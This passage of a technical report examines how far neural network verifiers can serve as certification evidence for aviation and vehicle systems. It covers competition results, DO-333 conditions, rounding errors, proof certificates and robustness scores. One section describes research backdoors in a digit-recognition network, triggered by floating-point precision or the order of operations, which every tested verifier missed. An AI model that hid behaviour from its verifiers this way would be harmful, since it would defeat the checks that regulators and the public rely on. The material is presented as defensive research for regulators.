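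These results don't show how often such collisions would happen. For comparison, the researchers ran 150 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude and found about one collision per 88,000 encounters. In another 150 million, with the aircraft converging in altitude, they found about one per 21 million. They chose speeds and angles evenly across the permitted range, so neither figure estimates the collision rate in real traffic. The random encounters also included none of the collisions in which the system's own aircraft flew faster than 452 feet per second.

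This result is compatible with earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues, in which the networks did better than the original table on most measures. Such studies compare the number of near collisions with and without the system, so a system can score well overall even if it causes some collisions. Bak and Tran analyzed the networks but not the table, so their work does not establish whether the compression caused the failures.

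### What closed-loop tools can handle

Developers of reachability tools compare them each year in a friendly competition at the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems. The controllers in these problems have at most a thousand neurons in five hidden layers, and none takes more than 12 inputs. Verifiers that examine a network in isolation can sometimes handle far larger networks, such as VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters.

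| Problem | Requirement | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows | All four tools proved it, each in under 4 seconds |
| Small four-rotor drone | Climb to a set height and stay there | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges 100 times narrower |
| Pole balanced on a moving cart | Settle within 8 seconds, with a correction every 0.02 seconds | Only CORA proved it, after cutting the starting ranges to 40% |
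| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | No tool proved it for the full range of starting speeds |

In the docking problem, the simulated spacecraft behaved well, but CORA's calculated set of positions grew until it was useless. The cart problem is difficult partly because frequent corrections require many steps, and each step can add error. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, and that the main improvement was JuliaReach's speed.

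The way a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. In one problem, CORA verified two controllers that each steer a robot around an obstacle. It took 412 seconds to verify the controller trained in the ordinary way, and about 2 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points.

Two other results show how much a verification result depends on the rest of the system. VerticalCAS is a research version of ACAS X that uses nine small networks to order climbs and descents. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that it avoids a near collision over the next ten seconds if the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, the same networks fail to prevent a near collision. The second result is from a pendulum problem,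 where immrax found a violation and the other three tools found a proof. Immrax treats the controller as acting continuously, whereas the competition's controllers act at fixed intervals. An authority therefore needs to check that the pilot's response and the timing in the mathematical model match those of the real aircraft.

### Requirements that can be written as formulas

These controllers receive measured quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write their requirements as inequalities. The same is true of the maintenance function that EASA and Collins Aerospace examined in their April 2023 ForMuLA report. Its network estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing, and ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance.

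Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, call two of the requirements stability and monotonicity. Stability limits how far the estimate f(x) may move when the readings x change slightly:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ within a distance δ of x.

Monotonicity requires, for example, that the predicted life does not increase when the readings indicate more wear.

EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help show stability, robustness and intended behavior for some of EASA's key learning assurance objectives. The project also used statistical methods to check data quality. The Collins RUL benchmark, on which seven verifiers settled every instance in 2026, is based on the project's use case.

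The proofs cover less than the requirements do. An engineer wants the estimate to be stable for any readings a bearing might produce. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replace this requirement with many local properties, each covering the neighborhood of one example in the test data. They leave for future work how closely the local properties approximate the general one. Ladner and colleagues explain that in the competition version, each robustness property covers changes to between 2 and 16 of the network's several hundred inputs.

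Stability also does not guarantee accuracy. A network that always predicted 500 hours would be perfectly stable but useless, so the applicant still needs test data to show that the estimates are right. EASA and Collins Aerospace add that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

In a 2023 presentation, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Darren Cofer of Collins proposed that small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could support functions up to assurance level A, because engineers may be able to show that such a network has no unintended behavior. EASA's initial guidance, by contrast, excludes levels A and B. Cofer did not extend his proposal to images, and he described perception as the hardest function to verify because the networks are large and their requirements are hard to state.

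### Why a pedestrian detector has no formula

To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian within 50 meters, a verifier would need a mathematical description, in pixel values, of every image that contains such a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write that description, and a car that had one could use it in place of the network. Faster verifiers would not solve this problem. Researchers instead prove something more limited or replace the camera with a model they can analyze.

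### Proving stability around known images

The most common approach is to prove local robustness around images that people have labeled. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) applies this approach to runway recognition. A homography describes how the appearance of a flat surface, such as a runway, changes when the camera moves, so the proofs concern changes that an aircraft would encounter.

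The researchers had to simplify the task considerably, reducing each image to 32 by 32 pixels and asking only whether it showed a runway. They counted a runway as present if it covered more than 25 pixels and absent if it covered less than one, and they left out everything in between. The omitted images probably include distant runways, which a landing system needs to find early. They also chose the images for verification from those the network already classified correctly, so the proofs do not cover runways that the network misses.

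Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, also point out that proving a network robust around individual images does not address its behavior over many steps. An error of a few centimeters in one position estimate is harmless to a taxiing aircraft, but the same error repeated in one direction could gradually take it off the runway. Their search found sequences of small image disturbances that took the aircraft off the runway.

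### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network, as in the verification competition's taxiing benchmark. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to analyze a light aircraft taxiing at 5 meters per second. A camera on the wing photographs the runway, and a perception network called TinyTaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline. A simple formula then sets the steering angle.

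The researchers trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that another network cannot tell from real ones. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a centerline dash is visible.

Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to bound the steering angle over all the images the generator could produce there, then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. A program marked the cells beyond the runway edge as unsafe, then repeatedly marked any cell from which the aircraft might reach an unsafe one.

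The unmarked cells cover most of the runway. An aircraft that starts in one of them stays on the runway, and if it starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it is near the center within 16 seconds. The result is inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outward. They probably don't have enough room to turn back.

The proof holds only for images the generator can produce, so the images used to train the generator matter. These came from a flight simulator and showed 200 meters of one runway. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the researchers reduced them from 200 by 360 pixels in color to 8 by 16 in grayscale. To test the generator, Katz and colleagues measured the difference between each training image and the closest image the generator could produce. This test can show that the generator never produces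 a centerline dash, but it would miss a problem with snow if the training images contain none.

After seeing their first results, the researchers also narrowed the limits on the generator's two extra inputs from −1 and 1 to −0.8 and 0.8, because values near the original limits often produced distorted images. They report that this made little difference to how well the generator matched the training images. But a narrower range also gives the verifier less to prove, so an authority should ask applicants to disclose and justify such choices.

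The more recent *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses generators whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. A proof then covers a stated range of conditions, which an authority can compare with the operational design domain.

One study tested its verification method on a simulated car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. It divided starting distances of up to 60 meters and speeds of up to 30 meters per second into 10,000 cells. A previous method, used with gray images and an older generator, could neither prove safety nor find a failure in 38% of the cells. The new method settled all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in the other 3,464. The network probably did not cause most of these failures, because the car needs about 57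 meters to stop from its top speed, and no controller could stop it in time from roughly a third of the starting combinations.

The gray version took 1,043 hours of graphics processor time. With color images and the new generator, the method settled 82% of the cells in 550 hours, and the researchers had not yet fully analyzed most of the rest. They also compared perception networks of different sizes. The largest network's distance estimates had an average error of 0.17 meters, compared with 0.38 meters for a smaller network. In ten hours, however, the method verified only 10 cells with the largest network and 120 with the smaller one. An applicant may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

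Akinwande and colleagues state that there is no formal guarantee that their generator matches the camera it replaces. They trained and tested it on simulated images, so they have not yet measured how closely it matches a real camera.

### Treating perception as a source of random errors

A statistical error model replaces both the camera and the network in the analysis. Engineers divide the runway into zones, run the network on labeled images from each, and count how often it reports the correct zone and each wrong one. These frequencies represent perception in a model of the moving aircraft, and a program calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analyzed TaxiNet this way in a case study cited by *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025).

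The size of the network no longer matters, and the result is a probability, which is how aviation authorities state their targets. But that probability depends on whether errors in successive images are independent. Suppose that near the left edge, the network reports "right edge" in one image out of 200, and that two such errors in a row would take the aircraft off the runway. If the errors are independent, the probability for any two consecutive images is 1 in 40,000. But consecutive images look much alike, so a skid mark that causes the first error will probably cause the second, and the probability could then be close to 1 in 200.

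The measured frequencies also apply only to conditions like those in the test images. If the engineers collected the images on dry days, the calculated probability may be wrong for a wet runway, even if the program computed it correctly.

### Recent work on vision-based landing

Landing suits verification better than pedestrian detection does because a runway has a simple shape and its corners have known coordinates. Given the aircraft's true position, engineers can calculate where each corner should appear in the image. Many systems therefore look for the corners, called keypoints, and estimate the aircraft's position from them. Engineers can then state the requirement as a limit on the error in that estimate. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a set of runway images for research, cites robustness proofs by Kouvaros and colleagues for networks that detect keypoints. Those proofs cover the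 perception stage but not the whole landing.

Other researchers measure how uncertain each answer is. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) gives every corner a range of likely positions and relies more on the corners with narrow ranges. These ranges are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that a range labeled 90% contains the true position about 90% of the time. The method was better calibrated on landing images than on other data, which the paper attributes to the landing images having less varied views and few hidden corners. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses similar estimates to reject faulty outputs during flight.

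*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* examines the features that a landing network computes from an image before producing its answer. Examining these features could reveal that a network relies on something other than the runway, but the paper acknowledges that fully explaining a deep network's decisions is not yet possible.

*LARD 2.0* finds that studies of vision-based landing typically use private data or images from a single simulator, and rarely describe the operational design domain in detail. Without that detail, an authority cannot tell which runways, weather and lighting the published results cover.

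## When a verifier's result can be trusted as evidence

Aviation authorities already accept mathematical proof about conventional software. DO-333, a supplement to the airborne software standard DO-178C, allows an applicant to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. Its companion, DO-330, covers tool qualification, in which an applicant shows that a software tool is reliable enough for its output to count as evidence. Both date from 2011, years before Reluplex, but their conditions show what an authority would want to know about a neural network verifier that returns "proved".

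### The precedent in conventional software

Before DO-333, applicants could use formal methods only as an "alternate method" and had to persuade the authority each time. Airbus did so for the A380, although *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) says this was apparently not easy. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) now lists DO-333 alongside DO-178C. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot) reports that Airbus and Dassault-Aviation have replaced part of their testing with proof. Both companies found this cost-effective because it saved time on work they had to repeat whenever the software changed.

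Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, describe the conditions that they and the rest of the drafting group proposed:

- The method must be sound, and the applicant must justify that it is.
- The applicant must state and justify every assumption, for example about the range of the data or the target computer.
- If engineers translate a written requirement into a formula, someone must check that the formula is faithful to it.
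- If engineers analyze the source code, they must show that the proved property survives translation into the program that runs on the aircraft.

The third condition is stricter than it sounds, as Joyce's example of a power controller with three inputs shows. If engineers leave one input out of their model, they might prove that the power stays off until a particular command arrives, even though the omitted input can also turn it on. DO-333 therefore calls for a conservative representation, a simplified model in which anything that can be proved is also true of the real system.

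A proof covers every case of the requirement it addresses, but it can't show that a requirement is missing. Brown and colleagues explain that applicants who replace tests with proof must also show that the requirements are complete and that the code has no unintended links between inputs and outputs and no unused parts. Some testing of the final program is always mandatory.

DO-330 grades a tool by the damage its mistakes could do. *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, by the testing-tool maker LDRA, lists the grades, from TQL-1 (most demanding) to TQL-5.

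| Role of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and the applicant uses its result to skip other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A neural network verifier belongs in one of the last two rows. Authorities currently allow machine learning only at level C and below, so a verifier would need only the lowest grade if they applied this table to machine learning. DO-333's conditions on the proof itself would be much harder to meet.

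| Condition | Conventional software | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method | Mature tools exist | Usually sound only for exact arithmetic, which the installed network does not use |
| Formula faithful to the requirement | Often possible | Possible for a few measured inputs, but nobody can write one for "pedestrian" |
| Property survives translation | Engineers check the compiler's output | Several conversions separate the trained model from the installed one |
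| Complete requirements | Review, with structural coverage as a fallback | Local properties leave most inputs uncovered, and structural coverage reveals almost nothing |

### Wrong verdicts in the verification competition

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their results are wrong. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a right result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a tool gains points overall as long as fewer than one in 16 of its results are wrong. Gaining points overall would be a very low standard for safety evidence.

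Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice. The first time, they accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property with no numerical tolerance when they reran it. The second time, they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, because some counterexamples had broken a property on one computer but not on another.

| Tool | Wrong results, exact check | Wrong results, with tolerance |
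|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

These counts include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample, as well as false proofs. With the tolerance, 433 proofs went from being scored as right to being scored as wrong, 382 of them SobolBox's. Some of those proofs may still be correct. For example, if a property requires an output of at least 0 and the lowest possible output is 0.0000005, the property holds, but the tolerance makes an input that produces that output count as a counterexample. An applicant can avoid such disputes by proving a slightly stronger property than it needs, such as an output of at least 0.001.

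In 2026 the organizers changed the rule so that a counterexample that breaks the property only within a tolerance still earns points but can no longer overturn another tool's proof. Under the new rule, Ladner and colleagues list one wrong result for the winner, α,β-CROWN; 94 for NeuralSAT; and 955 for Agate, an early version of a new tool. They list none for PyRAT or for Vibecheck, the verifier built with an AI coding tool.

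A clean record is only moderately reassuring, because nobody knows the right answer to most instances, and the organizers usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks avoid this problem. One encodes logic problems with known answers. In the other, SoundnessBench, every instance has a counterexample, so a tool that reports a proof probably has a bug. The designers planted some of the counterexamples where ordinary searches tend to miss them. An authority could likewise ask for a verifier's results on networks with planted faults before accepting its proofs about a real network.

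### Rounding errors

Computers usually do arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216 because the format has too few digits to store 16,777,217. The order of operations can therefore change the result. For example, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1.

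Rounding can make a proof unreliable in two ways. The verifier's own calculations may contain rounding errors, or the proof may be correct for an ideal network with exact arithmetic but not for the installed network, which rounds its numbers.

Researchers had exploited both weaknesses by 2021. Zombori and colleagues built networks that cause numerical errors in the optimization programs inside some complete verifiers. Jia and Rinard used numerical error to refute robustness claims that verifiers had reported as proved. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports that Jia and Rinard's attack works only when the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Szász and colleagues also tried the attack by Zombori and colleagues on a range of verifiers, and it misled three of the eight configurations for which they obtained a result.

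Szász and colleagues then built stronger attacks by adding a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when triggered, to a network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was a neuron that performs a sum like the one above and so detects how the computer does arithmetic. In one version, the network read 98.11% of digits correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another version responded to the order of addition. With the same software on a graphics processor, it read 0.11% of digits correctly when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

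The researchers tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN, a component of the competition's winner. All ten missed the precision backdoor and the hardest order-based backdoor, although none of the study's eight computing setups triggered the latter.

These attacks require someone to sabotage the network, so they matter most to an applicant that buys a model from a supplier. Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that solves the problem, but they think a solution will need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier reproduces exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit. A verifier could more easily reproduce the calculations of an aircraft computer that always adds numbers in the same order than those of a graphics processor that divides up the work differently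 each time.

Some developers say their verifiers account for rounding errors. PyRAT's developers, for example, say it maintains floating-point soundness. An authority should ask whether such a claim covers only the verifier's arithmetic or also the arithmetic of the installed network.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters in networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray tested a program that uses an inequality to certify local robustness. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the winning score leads every other score by more than L × ε, no input within distance ε can change the answer. For example, with L = 5 and ε = 0.3, a lead of 2 is enough because the lead can shrink by at most 1.5.

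*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a program that calculates with exact fractions, and its developers proved that the code is correct. Murray still found false certificates, but for ordinary networks they occurred only at distances of about two millionths or less. Murray found no false certificate for any test image at the distances people normally use.

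Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit-recognition network and cancelled it in the next layer. This change makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers produce large rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33% of digits correctly, and the program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. For a network that classifies small color photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

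Murray's remedy is to calculate the largest possible rounding error and require the winning score's lead to cover that too. The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and had little downside on most networks. Rounding is therefore manageable for networks of this kind if someone calculates its effect.

### From the verified file to the installed network

A verifier normally reads a network from a file that engineers have exported from their training software. Other programs convert the network again to run on the aircraft's or car's computer. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists ways these versions can differ, including mismatched image preparation, different treatment of image borders, and settings meant only for training. Suppose the verified file expects pixel brightness between 0 and 1, but the camera software supplies values from 0 to 255.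 The proof would be correct but would cover almost none of the inputs the network receives.

Conventional software has the same difficulty, which is why DO-333 calls for applicants to show that a property still holds after translation. For a network, an applicant could verify the final converted version directly, or prove that its outputs stay within a set tolerance of the original's. With the second approach, a property proved for the original with enough margin would also hold for the converted network. For example, if the verifier shows that the original's position error never exceeds 4 meters, and conversion changes the output by at most 0.5 meters, the converted network meets a 5-meter limit.

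*TorchLean* avoids some of the conversions by running and verifying the network from a single definition. This definition is written in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. *TorchLean* accepts results from outside verifiers only after Lean has checked them. However, the proof does not cover the fast routines for graphics processors, so users still have to trust those.

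### Results that other people can check

Anyone with the network can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, so they don't have to trust the verifier. For safety evidence, this check should use the installed version of the network on its real hardware, since the 2025 competition showed that results in borderline cases can differ between computers.

A claim that no counterexample exists needs a different kind of support. Some verifiers can produce a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a much simpler program can check. The small network from earlier, with y = |z|, shows what a certificate contains. The claim is that y − 0.5z never falls below −0.1. The certificate gives two cases and a multiplier for each:

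- If z ≥ 0, then y = z, and a counterexample would need 0.5z < −0.1. Multiplying z ≥ 0 by 0.5 gives 0.5z ≥ 0, a contradiction.
- If z ≤ 0, then y = −z, and a counterexample would need −1.5z < −0.1. Multiplying −z ≥ 0 by 1.5 gives −1.5z ≥ 0, also a contradiction.

Finding the right cases and multipliers is the hard part, while the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every z and that the arithmetic is right. A theorem called Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as fractions so the checker can work without rounding.

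Real certificates may contain an enormous number of cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes them as often too large for practical use. The paper's best method removes facts that the proof doesn't need. It made certificates 37 to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88%, but made verification take 7 to 20% longer.

The checker must also be trustworthy. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the verifier Marabou contains a checker that itself uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that researchers have since built the first checker for neural networks that has been proved correct. Most competition tools have not reached this stage, and Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal.

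Researchers can also verify the verifier itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes this as close to infeasible for a mature tool, but it is possible for small programs and for parts of larger ones. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) proved that the central component of the verifier VeRAPAk divides up a problem correctly and always finishes. The proof does not cover the routines that analyze the pieces, which users can replace.

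An easier safeguard is to run two different verifiers and compare their answers. Pothon, a specialist in tool qualification, notes that DO-330 mentions using dissimilar tools as one alternative to ordinary qualification. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they share a method or an assumption. All ten configurations that Szász and colleagues tested missed the same two backdoors, so running several of them would not have revealed either one.

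Certificates could make qualification much easier. In a paper for Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, EASA wrote that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but that if people rely on them without such a check, the applicant should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA was discussing AI-based tools, but DO-178C applies the same principle to ordinary ones, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). An applicant could therefore use a fast, unqualified verifier and qualify only the certificate checker. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), a study for NASA, investigated this arrangement for conventional software.

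A verifier's certificate does not remove other doubts. If the certificate covers an ideal network in an exported file, the applicant still has to account for the effects of rounding and conversion.

### Software proofs written by AI

AI can now help write machine-checked proofs. If a trusted program checks every step, it matters little to a regulator who wrote the proof, but people still have to confirm that the theorem states the property they intended. Murray developed the proofs behind the new rounding check with Claude Code and ChatGPT, then personally audited the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems. However, a separate Python program performs the rounding check, and nobody has formally verified that program.

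The same approach could help with the conventional code around a network, such as the program that prepares camera images, the loop that runs the network, or a certificate checker. It might even make it practical to fully prove a mature verifier correct. But a proof that a program never crashes provides no evidence that the network inside it recognizes pedestrians.

### Who runs the tools

The applicant usually runs the verifier, since it has the network, the data and the engineers who know both, and it also decides what to report. A company could run the verifier on 20,000 images and report only the 10,000 that gave proofs, without stating anything false. An authority can prevent this by agreeing with the applicant beforehand on the properties, images and time limits, and asking for every verdict, including "unknown".

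Authorities also delegate work. The FAA can authorize a manufacturer's engineers to make some findings on its behalf, and European vehicle authorities appoint test organizations called technical services. These delegates may know the product or the method better than the authority's own staff. But the manufacturer usually pays them, so the authority needs enough expertise to supervise their work.

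An authority would get the most independent result by running the tools itself. Computing power need not be an obstacle, because each tool in the 2026 competition ran on a single rented machine. Ladner and colleagues have also published their evaluation platform, which a laboratory can install on its own server. Choosing meaningful properties to check and interpreting the answers takes scarcer skills than running the tools.

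Much of that expertise has historically been in industry. Joyce lists 25 people in the group that drafted DO-333, with one from the FAA and one from EASA. Most of the others worked for manufacturers, suppliers and toolmakers. The list dates from about 2006 to 2009, so it does not describe the authorities' current staff, but more recent signs are similar. EASA's 2026 paper suggests that authorities should form a group with expertise in certification, data, cybersecurity and other fields, and many authorities presumably lack that expertise. Two other signs are that Collins and the FAA spent a year on one level D function, and that the US car industry doubts whether any country can assess safety cases in depth.

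EASA advises authorities to ask what documents, audit access and test evidence they need, what they can review directly, and what may need independent assessment. For a verifier's results, the answers depend on the task.

| What the authority wants to check | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A counterexample | The installed network, or a way to send inputs to it |
| A proof certificate | The network's weights, the stated property, the certificate and a trusted checker |
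| Whether the applicant chose the images fairly | The full data set and a record of the selection |
| Whether the proof applies to the installed network | Conversion records and the final version of the network |

Companies often treat weights and data as trade secrets. An authority that cannot get copies could check certificates on the applicant's premises with its own checker, or have a technical service do so under a confidentiality agreement. The authority could also choose the images itself and disclose them only after the applicant has frozen the network.

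## What robustness scores measure, and how they relate to reliability

A verifier checks one region of inputs at a time, so a regulator reviewing a detector may receive thousands of results. Developers usually condense these, or the results of ordinary tests on altered inputs, into a robustness score. People can easily mistake this score for reliability, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a given time or distance in real use.

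### The main scores

Suppose a network decides whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, and it is right for 950 of 1,000 test photographs. An engineer then runs an attack program that can change the brightness of each pixel by up to two steps out of 255. For 380 of the 950 photographs, the program finds a change that makes the network wrong. The network's accuracy under attack is therefore 570 out of 1,000, or 57%.

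Next, a verifier proves that no permitted change can alter the answer for 480 of those 570 photographs, which gives a certified accuracy of 48% at that distance. For the other 90, the attack finds no change that alters the answer, and the verifier runs out of time. The true share of photographs that withstand every permitted change is therefore between 48% and 57%. A better attack may lower the upper figure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defenses that had seemed to work.

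Accuracy under natural corruption measures how often the model is correct in conditions such as fog or blur. The engineer adds simulated fog of a chosen density to all 1,000 photographs and counts the correct answers. The score is an average, since the test doesn't search for the worst possible fog. It also depends on how closely the simulated fog resembles real fog.

For networks that output a number, the usual score is sensitivity, such as how many meters a distance estimate shifts when the image becomes ten steps brighter.

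### Randomized smoothing

Large image networks are hard for most verifiers to certify. Randomized smoothing works for a network of any size because it builds a new classifier using only the network's outputs. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each one, runs the network on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

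Let p be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. When there are two possible answers, Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 2.33 for 0.99. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

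The proof is based on the worst network that could have produced this value of p. Changing the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. This does the most harm when a flat boundary between the two answers lies perpendicular to the move. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the center of the cloud, and the move brings the center d/σ standard deviations closer to it. The majority answer can change only once the center reaches the boundary, at d = σΦ⁻¹(p). A larger radius cannot be guaranteed from p alone, because the real network might be this worst one. With more than two answers, the radius also depends on the probability of the runner-up.

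To measure the distance, an engineer scales brightness to run from 0 to 1, squares the change in each number that makes up the image, adds the squares and takes the square root. A radius of 1.16 covers a change of 29 brightness steps in 100 of those numbers, or 9 steps in 1,000 of them. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and if all of them change equally, the radius covers less than one step each. Brightening the whole image by one step, which nobody would notice, is a change of about 1.5. The classifier will probably still give the right answer on the brightened image, but the certificate doesn't cover that change or the far larger one caused by fog.

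Engineers have to estimate p because nobody can calculate it exactly for a neural network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) reports that Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to set a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is 0.5 or less, the method gives no certificate. If 99,000 copies agree, the limit is about 0.989, which reduces the radius slightly, to 1.15. Even if every copy agrees, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so a set of 10,000 could contain about ten false ones.

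The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a car would have to run its network on many noisy copies of every camera frame to benefit from it. The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.5 correctly classified 57% of unaltered photographs. Its certified accuracy was 37% at a radius of 1 and 19% at a radius of 2. Later methods have improved on these 2019 scores, but a larger radius still requires more noise, which hides more of the image.

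### Different meanings of robustness and stability

When an applicant reports that a model is "stable", the meaning may depend on which document the applicant follows. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers assessing the robustness of neural networks, with an overview in part 1 and formal methods in part 2. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, compares these documents with EASA's guidance.

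ISO/IEC defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances", which includes both ordinary and adverse inputs. EASA reserves "robustness" for adverse conditions and calls the ordinary case "stability". ISO/IEC 24029 uses "stability" more narrowly, to mean that the output stays the same throughout a given set of inputs. If the output is a number that may change slightly, ISO/IEC calls the property "sensitivity". The limit that Kirov and Rollini called stability in the bearing-life network is therefore sensitivity in ISO/IEC's terms.

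| What the engineer checks | EASA's term | ISO/IEC 24029's term |
|---|---|---|
| Training on slightly different data gives a similar model | Stability of the learning algorithm | None |
| The chosen class stays the same under small changes | Stability of the model | Stability |
| A numerical output moves only slightly under small changes | Stability of the model | Sensitivity |
| Performance holds up in adverse conditions | Robustness | Robustness |
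| The right inputs influence the output | Explainability | Relevance |

EASA also distinguishes edge cases, in which one condition has a rare value, from corner cases, in which the combination of conditions is rare. For a runway camera, a very low sun could be an edge case, and a low sun combined with a wet runway could be a corner case.

ISO/IEC 24029-1 describes an assessment in six steps: state the robustness goals and measures, plan the tests, run them, analyze the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system meets the goals. The developer chooses the goals and thresholds, so following the process does not guarantee any particular level of robustness. A regulator needs to know which property the developer tested, on which inputs, and against what threshold.

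European law has not supplied those limits. The EU AI Act asks for "appropriate" robustness, and the aviation standard ED-324 is still a draft.

### What MLEAP found in three aviation functions

MLEAP tested these ideas on real aviation tasks. EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023) gives the project's budget as 1.475 million euros and its dates as May 2022 to May 2024. Three organizations did the work: Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French national testing laboratory; and Numalis, a software company. Numalis sells the formal-analysis tool that the project used on two of the tasks and describes itself as an editor of the ISO/IEC standard on AI robustness, so it had an interest in how formal methods performed. The final report represents the contractors' views, not EASA's, but EASA still included the project when it described its approach to Asia-Pacific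 authorities in September 2026.

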